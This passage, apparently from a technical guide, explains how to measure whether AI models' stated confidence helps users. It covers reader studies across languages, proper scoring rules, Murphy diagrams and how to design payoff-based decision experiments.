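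The researchers then simulated an assistant whose wording followed its internal confidence by keeping only the estimates from cases where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low model confidence. Both gaps narrowed, but the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They gave the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but lacked the knowledge to replace it, which in the cost-loss model means they had a better probability but no effective precaution to take.

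### Confidence displayed beside the answer

A developer can also display confidence separately from the text. Warren and colleagues tested such displays in a study published in October 2026, with data from March to June 2025. The eight people they interviewed interpreted a confidence percentage in several competing ways, and some switched between interpretations within a single conversation. Most preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, though others found percentages vague because nothing explained where they came from.

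Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 AI users in the United States. For health advice, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot isn't confident. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer, far behind searching online or looking at the sources.

In one experiment, 5,151 people each saw a screenshot of a chatbot's answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. Some participants saw high or low confidence expressed as a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase accompanied by sources. Others saw only sources, or no indicator. Participants rated the answer's accuracy on a five-point scale, and the average was 3.77 with high confidence and 3.62 with low confidence. Percentages had no clear advantage over labels.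 The difference would probably have been larger if participants had read 85% and 30% as the chance that the answer was correct. But a five-point rating isn't a probability, so these results can't be converted into a reader function.

Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust or their overall impression of the chatbot, while correctness had a very large effect. This is unsurprising for a single answer, since someone who knows it is wrong no longer needs an estimate. The level of confidence still had a small effect. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence.

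### Differences between languages

A table based on English speakers may not work in other languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, all released in 2024. They prompted the models to express their certainty while answering exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. When GPT-4o sounded certain, it was wrong about 15% of the time, with a low of 11% in English and a high of 18% in Mandarin. The Llama models were wrong in 39% and 49% of such answers.

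GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, but this may not protect Japanese speakers from relying on it too much. The researchers recruited bilingual people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Participants saw the opening words of answers to hard geography questions and decided whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. Japanese speakers relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. They also relied on 79% of the Japanese answers that sounded certain, compared with an average of 66% for such answers in English across all three groups.

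Rathi and colleagues multiplied these reliance rates by GPT-4o's error rates to estimate the risk of overreliance on confident answers, which came to 11.7% in Japanese and 7.5% in English. These estimates are rough because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from trivia.

Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages to give a range for each hedged answer, since a single number would hide how vague the phrases are. The average range was 22 to 29 points wide, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values than others to the least certain phrases, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to the most certain ones. This seems to contradict Rathi and colleagues' finding that Japanese speakers relied more on confident answers, but that study asked whether people would rely on the AI, not how confident it seemed. A reader might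 find a phrase modest and still rely on the answer, because modest phrasing is customary in Japanese. The evidence is thin, with only seven to ten raters per language, and the phrases differed between languages.

### Long answers with several claims

A long answer rarely has a single probability. Suppose an assistant is 95% sure that a battery fits, 90% sure that the seller is authorised and 60% sure that the warranty will survive the replacement. The average is about 82%, but the chance that all three claims are correct is only 51% if the claims are independent. A shopper who cares only about the fit needs the 95% figure, and one who mainly wants to keep the warranty needs the 60% figure.

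Duan and colleagues average all the uncertainty phrases in an answer, citing evidence that listeners do the same when one statement contains several. Averaging is reasonable for "I think it's probably a fit", where both hedges apply to one claim, but it would misrepresent the answer about the battery. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* instead splits a response into separate assertions and scores each one. Band and colleagues' reader function deals with the problem by using the whole text to estimate the answer to one particular question. An evaluator can choose the question that the user's decision depends on.

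Scoring each claim separately can miss some of what makes readers doubtful. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, asked 12 people to mark anything in long AI-generated texts that seemed uncertain. The participants marked single words, sentences and whole passages, as well as conflicts between statements. One noticed that a text said something had been observed in 1054 but first detected in 1968. Each date might look plausible alone, and separate scores would not reveal the contradiction.

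### Errors in the conversion

The most serious error is to score a number that the user never sees. When an evaluator asks for a percentage, a model might answer that it is 73% sure a battery fits. In ordinary use, the same model might just answer "Yes, it fits", which most readers would take as confident. If the 73% is well calibrated, the evaluation credits the model for expressing uncertainty that it never conveyed to the user. Internal probabilities cause the same problem. They were the best-calibrated measure in Terranova and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, but they show only what a model could have told its users.

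Another mistake is to average readers' interpretations of a phrase before working out their decisions. Suppose half of an assistant's users read "likely" as 50% and half as 90%, and 70% of its "likely" answers are correct. The average reading is also 70%, so the assistant appears to be calibrated. If relying on a wrong answer means a loss of 20 and checking means a loss of 5, users should check any answer they think is less than 75% likely to be correct. A reader with the average interpretation would check every "likely" answer and lose 5 each time. In fact, only half the users check. The other half rely on the answers and lose 6 on average, so the average loss across all users is 5.5. The evaluator should work out each reader's decision first and then average the losses.

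Screening can also remove the disagreement that an evaluator needs to measure. Tao and colleagues kept 12,762 of 50,000 ratings, discarding those far from the average of raters they considered reliable. Terranova and colleagues excluded raters whose answers fell outside set limits, including three of the ten Hindi speakers. Some of these people were probably careless, but others may have reported how they actually understand the phrases, and an assistant's users will include people like them.

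Researchers often save time by using a language model instead of people to convert confidence expressions into probabilities. Petridis and colleagues gave 11 probability words to 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the models' average readings were close to human ones for most words. The main exception was "possible", which the models put at about 51%. But the words appeared without a claim attached. In earlier work that Petridis and colleagues describe, models read the same phrase as a higher probability when they judged the accompanying statement to be true, and this bias was much larger than in people. A model that has learned that a battery doesn't fit may therefore read "it probably fits" as a lower probability than a shopper without that information would. Researchers who use a model this way should compare its estimates with those of real users, especially on wrong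 answers that the model can recognise and the users can't.

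## Scoring stated confidence with proper scoring rules

An evaluator who has a probability for each answer and knows which answers were correct needs a score for how well those probabilities match the results. A single answer reveals little, so scores are averaged over many answers. Different scores can favour different assistants.

Two more hypothetical assistants, D and E, answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 80 right. Assistant D always states 80% confidence. Assistant E states 95% for 60 of its answers, of which 54 are right, and 50% for the other 40, of which 26 are right. Like Assistant A, D is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate. E does discriminate, but it is overconfident in the first group, where 90% of its answers are right, and underconfident in the second, where 65% are right.

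### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability that an answer is correct and y is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. An answer given at 95% confidence has a squared error of 0.0025 if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. Assistant D's Brier score is 0.160 and Assistant E's is 0.1555.

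The logarithmic score, or log score, is −ln p for a correct answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, so it depends on how much probability the assistant gave to what turned out to be true. At 95% confidence, a right answer scores 0.05 and a wrong one scores 3.0. D averages 0.500 and E averages 0.485, so E does slightly better on both scores. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952 and, according to *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006), suggested that funding for Britain's Met Office should vary with it.

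Both are proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and as strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. For the Brier score, the proof takes two lines. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p. The expected score is

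q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (p − q)² is smallest when p = q.

Many reasonable-looking scores are improper. One is the absolute difference between p and y, where lower is better. A model that believes an answer is 70% likely to be correct would expect a score of 0.42 if it reported 70%, but 0.30 if it reported 100%. A developer who chose models by this score would end up with models that always express certainty. Bröcker and Smith argue that propriety matters even when nobody is trying to influence the forecaster, because an improper score can rank a forecast whose probabilities are exactly right below a rival. Their argument therefore also applies to probabilities that an evaluator has taken from readers or from a phrase table.

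The two scores differ most when stated confidence is close to certainty. If Assistant E stated 99% instead of 95%, its Brier score would be 0.159, still slightly better than D's, but its log score would be 0.559, clearly worse than D's. If it stated 100%, its Brier score would equal D's, and its six confident errors would make its log score infinite.

In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) compared four sets of day-ahead forecasts of solar flares from 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193) but an infinite log score. They quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who objected that the log score makes it "an unforgivable sin" to call an extremely improbable event impossible. That severity may be right for an assistant that tells someone two drugs are certainly safe together.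 In a general test of thousands of answers, though, a single wrong answer given with 100% confidence would make the log score infinite however well the model did on the rest, so an evaluator who uses the log score should probably also report the Brier score.

### Separating calibration from discrimination

Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

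To calculate miscalibration and discrimination, the evaluator groups answers by stated confidence. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the confidence stated in each group and the share of the group that is correct. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and the share of all answers that are correct. Both averages weight each group by its size. Uncertainty is r(1 − r), where r is the share of all answers that are correct.

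| | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant D | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Assistant E | 0.0105 | 0.015 | 0.160 | 0.1555 |
| Assistant E, relabelled to state 90% and 65% | 0 | 0.015 | 0.160 | 0.145 |

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* uses the relabelled forecasts to get the same parts another way. Miscalibration is how much the score improves when the evaluator replaces each stated probability with the observed frequency, here 0.1555 − 0.145. Discrimination is how much better the relabelled forecasts score than the base rate alone, here 0.160 − 0.145. The same subtractions work for the log score and other proper scores.

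If a model states only two levels of confidence, an evaluator can group its answers by level. But if it states closely spaced levels such as 81%, 82% and 83%, each may have too few answers to give a reliable estimate of the share correct. Dimitriadis and colleagues sort the answers by confidence and merge neighbouring groups wherever the share correct falls as confidence rises, repeating this until no falls remain. The data, rather than the evaluator, determine the groups.

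The split matters because the two faults have different remedies. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2005) point out in *Comments on "Discussion of Verification Concepts in Forecast Verification"* that forecasters can in principle correct poor calibration from past records, but can do little about forecasts that fail to separate one situation from another. They add that most users take forecasts at face value and rarely have the records to correct them. A developer choosing between D and E should therefore prefer E and relabel its numbers before release. The choice is less clear for a user who receives E's numbers uncorrected.

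### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning researchers often report expected calibration error (ECE) instead. They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, take the absolute gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Assistant E's ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09. Assistant D's is 0, so D does better on ECE even though both proper scores ranked it second.

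Any model that knows its average accuracy can reach an ECE of zero by stating that figure for every answer. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that reliable weather forecasts are also easy to produce if they needn't carry much information. Stating the average works only while the questions stay equally difficult. If Assistant D got 60% right on another set, still stating 80% would give it an ECE of 0.2.

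The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If an evaluator put all of Assistant E's answers into one bin, the average confidence would be 77% and the share correct 80%. The ECE would fall from 0.09 to 0.03 because overconfidence in one group would cancel out much of the underconfidence in the other. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote a review of calibration measures, which warns that the choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results", on purpose or by accident.

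A common remedy is to report ECE beside a measure of discrimination, usually the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for Assistant D and about 0.69 for E. But Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, object that nobody can meaningfully combine the two numbers. If one assistant has the better ECE and another the better area, we can't tell from the two figures how much of one is worth giving up for the other. The parts of the Brier score are in the same units, so they can be added and subtracted.

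### What each score assumes about users

Proper scores can also be interpreted in terms of decisions. Let p now be the probability that an answer is wrong, which is 1 minus the stated confidence, and let y be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. This change leaves the Brier score the same. Set the loss from an unchecked error at 1, so that a check costs c for a user with cost-loss ratio c. That user checks the answer if p is greater than c.

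A user with perfect foresight would check only the wrong answers. Compared with that, checking a right answer wastes c. Relying on a wrong answer costs 1 when a check would have cost c, so the excess is 1 − c. For a given answer, the evaluator can add up this excess over all values of c from 0 to 1:

- If the answer is right, the users with c below p check it needlessly. The integral of c from 0 to p is p²/2.
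- If the answer is wrong, the users with c of p or more fail to check it. The integral of 1 − c from p to 1 is (1 − p)²/2.

Doubling either result gives (p − y)², so the Brier score is twice the average excess expense across users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Other proper scores correspond to other populations of users. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proved that one method of comparing forecasters covers all proper scoring rules and all simple two-action decisions. As Gneiting and Raftery describe the result, each rule corresponds to a set of weights on cost-loss ratios. The log score's weight at a ratio of c is 1/(c(1 − c)), which is about 101 at a ratio of 0.01 and 4 at a ratio of 0.5. A user who stands to lose 100 times the cost of a check therefore counts about 25 times as much as one who stands to lose twice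 the cost.

An evaluator who picks a score for convenience is also choosing how much different people's mistakes count. The Brier score gives half its weight to people for whom checking an answer is more than half as bad as the error it would prevent, and few people who ask about drug doses or tax returns are in that position. The log score gives more weight to people for whom an error would be much worse than checking, but it gives just as much to people for whom checking is nearly as bad as the error.

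### Murphy diagrams

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose weights can plot the average excess expense against every value of the cost-loss ratio c, with one curve for each forecaster. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, call this plot a Murphy diagram, after Murphy's work on similar displays in the 1970s. The area under each curve is half the forecaster's Brier score.

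If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, the first forecaster is at least as good for every user in the cost-loss model and under every proper scoring rule. The solar flare forecasts from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration were better than the Korean agency's in this sense. The Korean and Dublin curves crossed. Dublin's forecasts were better for users with ratios up to about 0.3, and the Korean forecasts were better for users with ratios above 0.5.

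The curves of Assistants D and E cross twice.

| Cost-loss ratio | User checks answers below | Lower expense |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.05 | More than 95% | Equal |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 90–95% | Assistant D |
| 0.10 to 0.35 | 65–90% | Assistant E |
| 0.35 to 0.50 | 50–65% | Assistant D |
| Over 0.50 | Less than 50% | Equal |

Suppose an unchecked error costs 20 and a check costs 1.4. The ratio of check cost to error cost is 0.07, so users should check any answer with stated confidence below 93%. Assistant D's users check all 100 answers, at a total cost of 140. Assistant E's users accept the 60 answers marked 95%, six of which are wrong, and check the other 40. The errors cost 120 and the checks cost 56, for a total of 176. Checking everything would have cost them less, but E's overconfidence put those 60 answers above the 93% threshold when only 90% of them were correct.

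If a check costs 6, the threshold is 70%. D's users now accept everything and lose 400 on 20 errors. E's users again lose 120 on the answers they accept, and checking the other 40 adds 240. Their total is 360, so the ranking reverses.

Relabelling E's confidence levels as 90% and 65% would remove the conflict. Users whose checks cost 1.4 would then check everything, at a total cost of 140, as they do with D. Users with ratios between 0.10 and 0.35 would still be better off with E, and nobody would be worse off. Ehm and colleagues cite a general theorem that if two forecasters both make ideal use of what they know, and one knows everything the other does and more, the better-informed one is at least as good for every user. The crossings in the table come entirely from E's miscalibration.

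Such clear rankings are rare when forecasters don't use information in that ideal way. Ehm and colleagues drew the curves of ten forecasters from an artificial dataset designed to resemble a public forecasting survey, with 21 events each. One forecaster was at least as good as the other at every threshold in only three of the 45 possible pairs. In the other 42, which forecaster was better depended on the user's threshold.

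Gaps between curves can also be due to chance. Over 186 quarters, professional economists in a survey predicted American recessions better than a statistical model at every threshold, but their advantage was statistically clear only at low cost-loss ratios. The Brier scores of Assistants D and E differ by 0.0045 over 100 questions, which would be far too little to choose between two real systems.

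### Limiting the range of users

Medical statisticians have criticised the Brier score because it averages over thresholds that no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues accept the criticism but think the remedy is a narrower average. Their bounded Brier score spreads the users evenly over a plausible range of cost-loss ratios, from a to b. The evaluator moves every probability below a up to a, and every probability above b down to b, then calculates the Brier score as usual. From that they subtract the score that perfect forecasts would get after the same adjustment, and divide by b − a. (The result is twice the average excess expense. The published formula leaves out this factor of two, which doesn't affect rankings.)

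Flores and colleagues tested a bounded Brier score, which covers only a chosen range of decision thresholds, on four models that predict breast cancer. Doctors may offer the preventive drug tamoxifen to women whose risk is above a threshold, and recommended thresholds run from 1.66% to 3%. One model, which the researchers had adjusted during training to focus on a 2% threshold, had a much worse ordinary Brier score than the other three, at 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 (lower is better). Within the recommended range, it was the best of the four, with a bounded score of 0.000545 compared with 0.000662.

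The same thing happens with Assistants D and E. E has the better ordinary Brier score and log score, but D is better for users over the range of cost-loss ratios that Richardson collected from real decisions, 0.01 to 0.125. Over that range, the average excess expense per answer is 5.4% of the loss for D's users and 5.9% for E's.

A narrow range also has a drawback, because the bounded score ignores differences between probabilities on the same side of the range. This makes the score proper but not strictly proper. If every user in the evaluation had a threshold of 93%, a model could state 100% for every probability above it and 0% for every probability below it without affecting its score. Those numbers would badly mislead anyone with a different threshold. Jolliffe and Stephenson similarly object that forecasters can usually improve their results on measures of economic value by hedging,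 which in Murphy's sense means reporting something other than what they believe. For a general-purpose assistant, it seems safer to use a wide range and publish the Murphy diagram.

In practice, most evaluations use cruder measures than these. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, on machine learning, machine learning in health, and fairness and accountability. At two of the three, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes/no classifiers reported accuracy, which weights both kinds of error equally and so suits only users with a ratio of 0.5. Fewer than 15% used a proper scoring rule.

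### Comparing assistants of different accuracy

Weather forecasters in the same city predict the same weather, so the uncertainty term is the same for all of them. An assistant's stated confidence is about its own answers, so the base rate, and with it the uncertainty term, changes from one assistant to the next. D and E avoid this problem because both get 80 answers right, but in most real comparisons the assistants differ in accuracy.

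An assistant that was always wrong and always stated 0% confidence would have a perfect Brier score of 0. One that was right 95% of the time and always stated 95% would score 0.0475. If users lost 20 points by accepting a wrong answer and 1.4 by checking an answer, those with the first assistant would check all 100 answers and lose 140, while those with the second would accept all 100 and lose 100 on five errors. The less accurate assistant gets the better score because the Brier score measures loss beyond what a user with perfect foresight would incur, and even that user would lose a lot when every answer needs a check.

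Adding the error rate to the Brier score corrects this. For evenly spread users, checking only the wrong answers has an average expense of half the error rate, so the sum equals twice the average total expense. It is 1 for the assistant that is always wrong and 0.0975 for the accurate one. An evaluator who has a particular decision in mind can compare total expenses directly.

### When better scores don't mean better decisions

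Weather services often report a Brier skill score, the proportion by which a forecast's Brier score improves on that of always stating the base rate. Assistant E's is 1 − 0.1555/0.160, or about 0.03. For users whose cost-loss ratios are evenly spread, the skill score is also their total saving as a share of what perfect forecasts would save them. Palmer and Richardson describe it as the average of relative value over all cost-loss ratios, but the two aren't quite the same, because users with more to gain count for more in the total. The simple average for Assistant E is just below zero.

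Palmer and Richardson use a related score, which also averages over different amounts of rain, to estimate the monetary value of forecast skill. If perfect forecasts would save the European economy €100 billion, they reason, then doubling the score from 0.1 to 0.2 would raise the saving from €10 billion to €20 billion. They present this as an idealised calculation, and it holds only if real users are distributed as the score assumes.

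That assumption can be far off for heavy rain. Richardson examined ECMWF's ensemble forecasts, made five days ahead, of more than 20 millimetres of precipitation in 24 hours. That much fell on only about 2% of occasions. Although the Brier skill score of 0.06 suggests that the forecasts were nearly useless, users with the most suitable cost-loss ratios could get about 60% of the value of a perfect forecast. The ROC skill score, which rescales the area under the ROC curve so that guessing gets 0 and perfect discrimination gets 1, was 0.65.

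The Brier and ROC skill scores disagree because they reflect the value of forecasts to different users. When an event is this rare, the forecast probability is seldom high enough for someone with a cost-loss ratio of 0.5 to act, so most users gain little if their ratios are evenly spread. The people who benefit have low ratios and should act on a small risk. Richardson thinks such users are more common in reality, and treats the Brier skill score as a rough lower bound on value and the ROC skill score as an upper bound. The upper bound can be too high for anyone who takes probabilities at face value, since the ROC curve ignores calibration. An assistant that is wrong 2% of the time may well produce the same contrast, with a tiny Brier skill score and confidence statements that are very useful to people for whom an error would be serious.

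Even for a single user, a forecast's value doesn't rise in proportion to its quality. In *Quality/value relationships for imperfect weather forecasts in a prototype multistage decision-making model*, Katz and Murphy (1990) analysed a series of decisions like those of a fruit grower protecting an orchard from frost. Forecasts had no value until their quality passed a threshold. Above it, equal gains in quality added more and more value as the forecasts approached perfection.

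In a one-off decision about checking an answer, the Brier score can similarly improve without any benefit to the user. Take a calibrated assistant that is right 80% of the time. Its user loses 20 from an error and 6 from a check, and so checks any answer with a stated confidence below 70%. If the assistant always stated 80%, the user would accept everything, at an average loss of 4 per answer. If it separated its answers into two equal groups, at 90% and 70%, its Brier score would improve from 0.160 to 0.150, but the average loss would still be 4 because neither group falls below the threshold. If the groups were instead at 100% and 60%, the Brier score would drop to 0.120 and the user's average loss to 3.

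## Designing a decision experiment with real users

The users in these calculations read stated confidence correctly and apply the threshold rule. Real people may skim past a hedge, misread it or check answers out of habit. To find out how much an assistant's statements of uncertainty help them, an evaluator has to give them a decision to make and add up the losses from their choices.

### Setting up the decision

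Assistant E, the example used earlier, marks 60 of its 100 answers at 95% and gets 54 of them right. It marks the other 40 at 50% and gets 26 right.

The evaluator first defines the decision. The uncertain outcome is whether the assistant's answer is right. Participants see the question, the answer and the assistant's stated confidence, then either accept the answer or check it, which always reveals the correct answer. The payoff rule deducts 20 points for accepting a wrong answer and 6 for any check.

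Participants should know all of this before they begin. They also need to know how often the assistant is right, which the evaluator can tell them or convey through practice questions. A short quiz will show whether they understand the payoff rule.

Pay should follow the same rule. The evaluator could give each participant 1,000 points for 100 questions and exchange the remaining points for money at a fixed rate. Other bonus schemes can change the decision participants face. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on decisions people made with AI help, and the schemes it found included large bonuses for the two highest scorers. A participant competing for those bonuses has a reason to gamble on doubtful answers, because an average score wins nothing.

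The evaluator then randomly assigns participants to groups that see uncertainty expressed in different ways. One group might see percentages, another hedges, and a third the same answers with no sign of confidence. A fourth group should answer the questions without AI. Each person should see only one form, since someone who has learned from percentages which questions the assistant is less likely to answer correctly could use that knowledge when reading hedges.

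Participants should make each decision before they rate the answer, because someone who has just called an answer helpful may feel committed to accepting it. In a study of first-time users, it is also better to wait until the end to reveal which answers were right. If participants find out after each question, they learn how reliable the assistant is, and their later decisions reflect that experience as well as the wording.

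### What underspecified experiments can show

Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024; the 2025 conference version is titled *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*) that researchers can call people's decisions biased or poor only if the participants had enough information, in principle, to work out the best choice. Many published experiments leave out part of this information. People who don't know the payoff rule, for example, have to guess what the researchers want, and their guesses will differ. The researchers then can't tell bad decisions from sensible decisions about a different problem.

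They illustrate this with an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights. Participants see an AI's prediction of whether each flight will be delayed, and they lose 50 cents whenever they book a delayed flight or turn down a punctual one. They know that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are delayed, and the instructions don't make clear what the AI's confidence percentage refers to. If 10% of flights are delayed, and the AI is right about 80% of the delayed flights and 80% of the punctual ones, only 31% of its warnings are correct. Researchers who saw people follow false warnings might call this overreliance, though without the base rate the participants couldn't have known that most warnings were false.

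Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. In 39 of them, participants faced a task with a correct answer, and all 39 papers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten gave participants enough information to identify the best choice, and three of those did so in only some conditions. Only seven of the 39 used the same rule to pay participants and to judge their decisions.

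The argument also applies to tests of stated confidence. If checking an answer deducts 1.4 points, users who believe Assistant E's "95%" lose 176 points per 100 questions, whereas they would lose 140 by checking every answer. If the evaluator hasn't told them that the "95%" answers are right only 90% of the time, the extra 36 points lost are due to the assistant's overconfidence, not to a mistake by the participants.

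People who use AI systems in everyday life aren't given a payoff rule. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and choose a course of action. They randomly assigned some participants to get help from a language model, and concluded that people were better off with online searches or their own judgement. That comparison doesn't require participants to share the same goal, because random assignment spreads different goals evenly across the groups. But if a participant chose more urgent care than the researchers thought necessary, they may have misjudged the illness or been unwilling to accept a small risk of something serious. Nobody can tell which unless the researchers set a penalty for each mistake.

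*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) measured well-being instead of setting a payoff rule. In this trial by the UK's AI Security Institute, a representative sample of 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships, 75% later reported following its advice, but their long-term well-being was not significantly different from that of people who had casual conversations. The result is evidence about the effect of the advice, but it doesn't show that following it was unreasonable, since these people couldn't have known how it would turn out.

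Hullman and colleagues accept that a loosely specified experiment with random assignment can show that AI help changed the results. They object to using such an experiment to judge the participants, and that narrower objection seems right. They also warn that applying any laboratory result to real life is "a leap of faith". An evaluator who wants to know both how well people use stated confidence and whether it helps them in real life will probably need a controlled experiment and a field trial. When the real payoffs are uncertain, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (*Explanations are a Means to an End*, 2025) recommend repeating the analysis over a class of payoff rules.

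### The rational baseline and benchmark

A participant's score is hard to interpret on its own. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, compare it with what an ideal decision-maker would score in the same experiment. The rational baseline is the ideal decision-maker's expected payoff without the displayed information, and the rational benchmark is their expected payoff with it. The ideal decision-maker knows how often each display goes with each outcome, so they treat Assistant E's "95%" as 90% and its "50%" as 65%.

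Someone who knows only that E is right 80% of the time should accept all 100 answers and lose 400 points, since checking them all would lose 600. An ideal user who also sees the stated confidence checks the 40 answers marked 50% and loses 360. The display can therefore reduce an ideal user's loss by at most 40 points per 100 questions.

Suppose that participants who see the stated confidence lose 372 points on average. The behavioural value of information is the amount by which they beat the baseline, here 400 − 372 = 28 points. They have captured 28 of the 40 available points, or 70%:

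share captured = (baseline expense − participants' expense) / (baseline expense − benchmark expense)

The formula resembles the one for relative value, but its best case is ideal use of this assistant's confidence rather than a perfect forecast. With a perfect forecast, users would check only the 20 wrong answers and lose 120 points. Teaching users to read E's confidence better could save them 12 points, and making its confidence more informative could save up to 240 more.

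Participants can also do worse than the baseline. If they check all the answers marked 50% and half of those marked 95%, they lose 480 points, 80 more than if they had ignored the display. In the bidding experiment in *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (2025), participants scored below the rational baseline with every display. Wu and colleagues set the behavioural value to zero in such cases, because the scores alone are no evidence that people got anything useful from the display.

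Real people without the display may not reach the baseline either. If they check 15 answers at random, they lose 430 points. The display then saves real users 58 points, more than the 40 it could save an ideal user, because it also stops some pointless checking. *Explanations are a Means to an End* calls this difference between randomised groups "behavioural value". An evaluator should report both the 28 points, which measure how well people used the information, and the 58, which measure how much it helped them.

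Each way of expressing uncertainty may need its own benchmark. If an assistant begins every answer with "I think", even an ideal decision-maker can't tell the doubtful answers from the others, so the best attainable expense is 400. A poor result in that group would come from the wording. The benchmark also assumes that participants know only what the evaluator shows them. Someone who repairs vacuum cleaners might beat 360 by spotting errors that E stated with confidence. To allow for this, the evaluator can ask participants for their own answers before showing them the AI's, and include the participants' answers in the information available to the ideal decision-maker.

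Asking participants how likely each answer is to be right can help explain a shortfall. A participant who puts both groups of answers at 80% hasn't picked up the difference between them. One who puts a doubtful answer at 65% and still accepts it has understood the display but made a poor choice. But these estimates can't replace the decisions. Wu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment based on fantasy sports and found that people's decisions were close to the best possible given what they had learned, while their probability estimates were much worse. In an experiment on predicting re-arrest, however, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that people did better at estimating probabilities than at making yes/no predictions (*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*).

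### Choosing the stakes and the sample

The gain from using a display can be very small compared with what participants earn by ignoring it. Wu and colleagues give the example of deciding whether to salt a car park on cold days. Participants would receive a dollar per decision, minus a cent for every point lost. An ideal decision-maker would lose an average of 7.96 points without the forecast's uncertainty, earning 92.0 cents, and 5.69 points with it, earning 94.3 cents. The difference is only 2.5%, so few people would study the display to earn it.

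Wu and colleagues found a similar problem in an award-winning experiment on when to leave for the bus. With one of the displays, about 80% of decisions earned more than 90% of the best possible payoff. But someone who ignored the display and always left at the same well-chosen time would have earned between 90% and 96% of that payoff, depending on the scenario. They suggest reducing everyone's pay by an amount that almost any participant would earn, so that the rest depends more on using the display.

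A small stake also makes the effect hard to detect. In the example with Assistant E, a group that captures 70% of the available value saves 0.28 points per question, while a single accepted error loses 20 points. Suppose the evaluator compares this group with one that accepts everything, and each decision concerns a different, randomly drawn answer. The evaluator would need about 10,000 decisions per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. At 40 questions per person, that is 250 people per group, and more if some people check much more often than others.

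Changing the task can increase statistical power more than adding participants. If a check deducts 4 points instead of 6, the baseline is still 400 but the benchmark falls to 280, so the available value triples to 120 points. Participants who captured 70% of it would save 0.84 points per question, and about 1,100 decisions per group would be enough to detect this difference. The evaluator should make such changes before collecting any data, and only if the new payoffs still resemble a decision that real users face.

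Another way to reduce the noise is to score each decision by the points it loses on average, so that luck doesn't affect the score. Accepting an answer marked 95% would lose 2 points, accepting one marked 50% would lose 7, and checking an answer would lose 6. This works only if participants can't recognise particular errors from their own knowledge, because the average scores wouldn't reflect that knowledge.

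The number of different questions also matters. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, note that some experiments estimated accuracy from as few as 15 items, while others used up to 500. Fifteen of E's answers would include about three errors, and recruiting thousands of participants wouldn't make those three more typical of E's errors in general.

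### Relying too much, too little or at the wrong times

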